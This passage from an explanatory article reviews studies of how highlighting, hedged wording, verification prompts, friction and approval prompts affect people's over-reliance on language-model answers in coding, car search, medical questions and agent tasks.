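If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average log probability is −0.34, which converts to a probability of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

This number measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. If a programmer could equally well call a variable "total", "sum", "result" or "count", and the model gives each name a probability of 25%, whichever name it writes will have an uncertainty of 75%, though all four are fine. A false claim can get a low uncertainty if the model has learned the mistake well. The model also calculates each probability from the words it has already written, so after a wrong name, the details that usually go with that name get high probabilities.

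The other signals also have gaps. Samples can agree because they all contain the same error, and models tend to overstate their confidence, as described earlier.

### Highlighting code

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared token probability with a signal closer to what programmers want to know, which is what parts of the code they will have to change. They had OpenAI's Codex, a code-writing model, attempt three short Python exercises, and all three attempts contained errors.

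To build the second signal, the researchers asked nine programmers to correct the code, with six working on each exercise. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it, and the tool highlighted tokens that at least four had changed. For comparison, it highlighted tokens with a generation probability below 0.694, which coloured almost the same amount of text (205 characters against 203).

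The highlights based on token probability and those based on predicted edits fell in different places. In an exercise about testing numbers, Codex had used "end" as a keyword, which does not exist in Python, written "True" and "False" without capitals, and given the function the wrong name. The token probability highlights marked none of these errors, but they did mark the correct word "def" at the start of the function. In another exercise, they marked a comment, some correct code and one of the two errors, while the predicted edit highlights marked both errors and nothing else.

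Thirty programmers at a large technology company then did all three exercises, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none. They had ten minutes per exercise.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

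Programmers finished significantly faster when highlights were based on predicted edits rather than token probability, and they found the predicted-edit highlights more useful. The share of unit tests (short programs that check the code) they passed did not differ significantly between the two. Token-probability highlights were not significantly better than no highlights on any of these measures, and programmers using them passed the fewest tests on all three exercises.

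In this task, accepting a wrong answer means leaving faulty code in place. When highlights marked the tokens predicted to need editing, programmers left those tokens unchanged 35.3% of the time, compared with 53.5% without highlights. Highlights based on token probability made little difference, with programmers leaving the marked tokens unchanged 73.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% without highlights. Programmers seem to have ignored highlights that did not point to a plausible mistake.

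Highlighting some of the code does not seem to have made programmers less careful with the rest. In the predicted-edits group, tokens without a highlight survived 87.1% of the time. In the group without highlights, tokens survived 79.3% of the time, but that figure includes the faulty tokens. Excluding them, a rough calculation from the published rates gives about 87% for that group too.

In one exercise, deleting a single highlighted "0" made the code pass every unit test but fail in a rare case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people who saw highlights based on predicted edits submitted this incomplete fix, compared with three of ten who saw highlights based on token probability and two of eleven who saw none. The three in the predicted-edits group took 6.8 minutes on average, less than the people who made the same mistake in the other groups. Vasconcelos and colleagues see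 this as a possible sign of over-reliance on the highlights, but the numbers are too small to tell.

The predicted edits came from people who had already corrected the same code, so the predictions were close to an answer key. A product would have to predict edits to code nobody had seen before, perhaps from records of what programmers changed in similar situations. The experiment shows how much a good error predictor would help, but not whether anyone can build one.

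### Highlighting search answers

The same problem arises with assistants that answer factual questions, and their users may have no unit tests to run. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 90 people choose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used a traditional search engine, and others used a GPT-3.5 tool that answered in sentences.

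On the first four pairs, people with the language model were right about as often as people with the search engine (95.3% against 92.3%). Over the whole experiment, they took 1.6 minutes per pair instead of 3.4. For the fifth pair, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the model often got wrong, because it gave the figure with the rear seats up when the task called for them folded down. Accuracy on that pair was 47% with the language model and 93% with the search engine. Thirty of the 51 people using the model asked only one question about the fifth pair, and 23 of those 30 got a wrong answer and followed it. Nobody asked about a measurement again after getting a wrong one, although the figure was strangely small for a large car.

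In a second experiment, 120 other people used a similar tool on three pairs of cars. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a token probability of 50% or less and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red highlighting. The first two pairs were easy for the model, and all groups did well on them. The model was likely to get the third pair wrong on the first try.

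| Highlighting | Right on the third pair |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

Both kinds of highlighting more than doubled accuracy, mainly by prompting more questions. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, two of 19 without highlights asked a useful follow-up question about the second pair, where the model was right, compared with five of 24 with highlights. For the third pair, where the model was wrong, the figures were two of 19 without highlights and 15 of 31 with them. The highlights thus slowed people down somewhat when the answer was right, but there was no sign that they led people to reject right answers.

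This was close to an ideal case for token probability. The researchers chose a question on which the model's errors came with low confidence. They also gave the model the correct measurements in advance for every query except the first one about the third pair, so anyone who asked again got the correct answer. In ordinary use, a second query to the same model may return the same error. The experiment also didn't test a wrong number highlighted in green, which people would have taken as a sign that they could stop checking. Even in these favorable conditions, more than four in ten people with highlights chose the wrong car.

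Highlights did not significantly change how reliable people thought the tool was. But in the published version of the study, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) report that people who saw highlights complained more often that the tool gave no sources. The colours seem to have made them want to check the answers, but they had only the tool itself to check against.

### One score, several steps or every word

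Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed uncertainty marking is better. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were right, and everyone saw the same text. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information, and another quarter saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw every word shaded by token probability, with darker red for more uncertainty, and could hide the shading below a threshold they chose. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

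| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading each word made people significantly more likely to agree with the model overall (73.0% against 67.4%). They accepted more right answers and also more wrong ones, as one would expect if the shading made the model look more trustworthy in general. The article is not entirely consistent about the wrong answers, since one of its tables gives 47.2% as the rate at which people accepted them without any display.

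The displays also affected whether people consulted other sources. People who saw the argument diagram clicked on a link for an estimated 31.8% of questions, against 55.7% for people without a display, and searched the web less (24.7% against 34.2%). One said the tool had already summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without outside help. People with the diagram did search the web more when the model was wrong (33.9%) than when it was right (15.7%), so they may have chosen better which answers to check, but they were no more accurate. If an assistant marks its uncertainty so clearly that people stop consulting other sources, they become more dependent on its estimate of its own reliability.

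The search experiment used a similar signal but had a very different result. It coloured only the numbers that decided the answer, and the errors had low token probability by design. The medical answers had shading throughout, and the researchers deliberately did not select them for good uncertainty scores. Readers who see a few dark words may also assume the pale ones have been verified, though the study did not test this. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, but opinions on it were more divided than on the other displays.

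### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports these rates, among others:

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
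| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. The differences between doubtful and confident phrases are too large to be chance. The results also show that ordinary language is a coarse measure of confidence. An assistant that is right 70% of the time has no obvious phrase to convey that, and "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may produce different behaviour even if the developer means the same thing by both.

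Microsoft's design guidance for AI products suggests the phrase "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to discourage over-reliance, citing an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024). In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Its answers were right for four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but…"). A fourth group had no AI.

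People who saw first-person hedges were right 72.8% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw plain answers, who were right 63.9% of the time. People who saw general hedges were right 67.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than with plain answers. People without the AI did as well as any group, at 74.2%. Judging from the published figures, plain answers would have helped people only if the AI had been right on more than about three-quarters of such questions.

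The effect of a hedge on a particular answer is easier to see by comparing hedged and plain answers within the same group:

| | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain answer | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| General group, plain answer | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| General group, hedged answer | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Both hedges reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong. It could only make people more cautious, and whether that helps depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong. A first-person hedge reduced over-reliance by 8.4 points on wrong answers and increased under-reliance by 3.0 points on right ones, so by these figures it improves accuracy if more than about 26% of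 the hedged answers are wrong. For a general hedge, the threshold is about 43%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of two groups of fewer than 100 people each. They follow the same logic as the condition for flags, and an assistant that hedged on answers it mostly got right would reduce accuracy.

People in the first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers even when the answers had no hedge (56.4%, compared with 67.0% for people who never saw one). Seeing "I'm not sure" in some answers may have made them more careful with all answers, or they may have been more careful from the start. They were also less willing to use the system, with an average intention to trust it of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw plain answers and 3.36 for people who saw general hedges.

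Readers do not always take a hedge as a statement about accuracy. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty, just over half of those who had seen hedges said it could not answer that particular question well. A few thought it hedged to seem human or avoid liability, and people who believe that have little reason to check the answer.

The medical participants agreed with 73% of the hedged answers in the first-person group, so they seem remarkably trusting compared with the 4% who relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's". But they saw a full answer with links and could look things up, so the hedge was only one of several things they could use to judge the answer.

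### Asking the user to check

A verification prompt asks people to confirm an answer before they use it. Hedges work partly by prompting the same kind of check. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones, and fewer based their final answer on the AI when it hedged (57.4% against 73.2%).

Checking can be superficial. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it. In the 2026 medical study, one person reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but was right on only half the questions. Links can still help. Participants in that study noticed broken links and concluded that the AI had made a mistake. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a later experiment by Kim and others in which clickable sources made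 people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones, while explanations increased reliance on both.

A verification prompt can be specific or general. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented. A prompt to look up each case by name would have given them a task with a clear result. The CRiDiT chatbot's warning, "Please verify the output carefully", doesn't tell users what could be wrong or where to look, which may be one reason it had no visible effect on trust.

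Designers can also make checking harder to skip by adding friction, a small obstacle in the interface such as a button users must press to see the answer or a delay before they can accept it. Ibrahim and colleagues list friction among the features that influence how much people rely on language models. Welzel and Vincent describe work by Buçinca and others on cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice. These reduced over-reliance, but often made systems less usable or less satisfying.

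Friction on every answer wastes time on the correct ones, so it makes sense to apply it selectively. The earlier system is right 80% of the time and flags 20 answers in 100, including 12 of its 20 errors. Adding a 15-second step before every answer takes 25 minutes, while adding it only before flagged answers takes five. If the step leads people to catch half the errors it covers, they catch ten errors when it precedes every answer and six when it precedes only flagged ones, which is three times as many per minute. The other eight errors appear without the step, and users who have learned to associate a delay with doubtful answers may assume that answers without one are correct. Developers who use selective friction therefore need to measure how users treat the answers without it.

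### Approval and clarification in agents

With agents, the user may not see a mistake until the agent has run the command, edited the file or sent the message. A common safeguard is an approval prompt, in which the agent describes its next action and waits for permission. The type of action triggers this check, regardless of how confident the model is or how carefully the user has been reading.

Suppose an agent asks for approval before each of 100 actions, two of which would do damage. Reading each prompt for ten seconds takes almost 17 minutes. A user who reads them all and refuses both harmful actions approves 98% of the prompts, while a user who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%. It is therefore hard to judge over-reliance from an approval rate unless the developer also publishes how many of the proposed actions were harmful. If ten of them were, a 98% approval rate would mean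 the user approved at least eight harmful actions.

If the agent asked only about actions that are hard to undo, and there were ten of these, including both harmful ones, the same user would refuse 20% of prompts. The prompts would take less than two minutes in total, and a user who finds a harmful action in one in five prompts has a reason to keep reading them. This design depends on sorting the actions correctly, because a harmful action misclassified as easy to undo gets no prompt. It also assumes that the user can judge the action. Someone who cannot program but has to approve a command has no independent judgement to add, like the patient consulting an AI doctor.

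Showing people more of the agent's work does not necessarily solve this. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by He and others in which people could see a language model's workflow step by step. Seeing the steps encouraged people to be more critical, but it overloaded them and did not improve the results they achieved with the model.

Clarifying questions address uncertainty about what the user wants, rather than about whether an answer is true. In the car experiment, many people pasted the question from the task into the search tool. If that text didn't say how to measure cargo space, asking whether the seats should be up or folded would have prevented the error. If it did, the model simply got the figure wrong and there was nothing to clarify. Users may not notice this difference. Ibrahim and colleagues include follow-up questions among the humanlike habits that affect how competent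 and trustworthy people think a model is, so a good question about the request could raise trust in an answer that is no more reliable.

### Measuring what the user does

Most of these cues depend on the model's confidence. The search tool coloured a number red whether the person was about to look it up or accept it. Highlighting is therefore more like the drone's reliability indicator than like the sentence that appeared after a poor choice.

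Results from this kind of support are also mixed outside language models. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. The interventions had positive effects in seven studies and negative effects in five, while six studies found no explicit effect.

A few recent systems base their cues on the user instead. The CRiDiT chatbot needed an observer to mark the flaws, and the assistant in *Adjust for Trust* had to ask for a rating after every question. Welzel and Vincent measured the text that people were already writing. Their writing interface shows writers, while they work, how much of their text resembles the AI's suggestion.

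Welzel and Vincent first had 47 people write an analytical piece and a creative piece about an O. Henry story. The AI's help was a finished answer for the analytical piece and a structured list of points for the creative one. Texts about the same story share some words anyway, so to measure how much similarity the help added, Welzel and Vincent compared every text with the same AI suggestion, whether or not the writer had seen it. Writers who saw the finished answer produced texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. Four students then tried the interface while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing.

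A study with four people can only suggest that the idea is worth testing. The AI suggestions in the main experiment contained no errors, so copying them was not over-reliance in the sense of accepting wrong advice, and Welzel and Vincent acknowledge that resembling a good suggestion can be an advantage. Their interface measures reuse, which a highlighting tool does not, but it lacks the tool's estimate of whether the answer is reliable.

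The data for both halves often exists already. The search tool recorded who asked a follow-up question, and the interface in the 2026 medical study recorded clicks on links. Of the 31 people who saw highlights and asked for the whole comparison about the third pair of cars, 16 did not ask a useful follow-up question. A tool could have shown only those 16 a second, more explicit prompt. It would sometimes prompt people who didn't need it, because it can't detect a search in another window or a user's expertise on cars. These experiments did not test this approach.

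### What deployed assistants do

In 2026, the cue most users saw was a standing warning. Villavicencio and colleagues write that all the major platforms warn users that the assistant can make mistakes and that they should double-check its answers, but that people often accept incorrect answers anyway. Because the same warning appears under right and wrong answers, at best it makes people more careful in general. The same article cites some evidence that it can, from work by Metzger and others in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced over-trust.

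Experience with AI errors may prompt as much checking as a warning does. In the 2026 medical study, many participants who saw no uncertainty display still checked the answers, because they knew that AI systems make mistakes or had received wrong answers before. The medical subject and the prominent search tools probably also encouraged checking, so people with everyday questions may check less.

Assistants also hedge in their own words. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, "I'm not sure" was the most common expression of doubt that chat models produced. But Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that current models often default to confident, fluent answers and cannot reliably express uncertainty, which limits how much users can learn from any hedge. Colouring text by token probability is simple to implement, and OpenAI's testing page for developers already offered it when Vasconcelos and colleagues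 ran their study. The colouring helped in the search experiment, where the errors had low token probability by design, but it did not significantly improve accuracy in the code experiment or in the 2026 medical study. Those two results give little reason to want it in a general assistant.

Microsoft's guidance warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the product's actual users. The word-level shading, for example, looked like a caution but made people agree with the model more.
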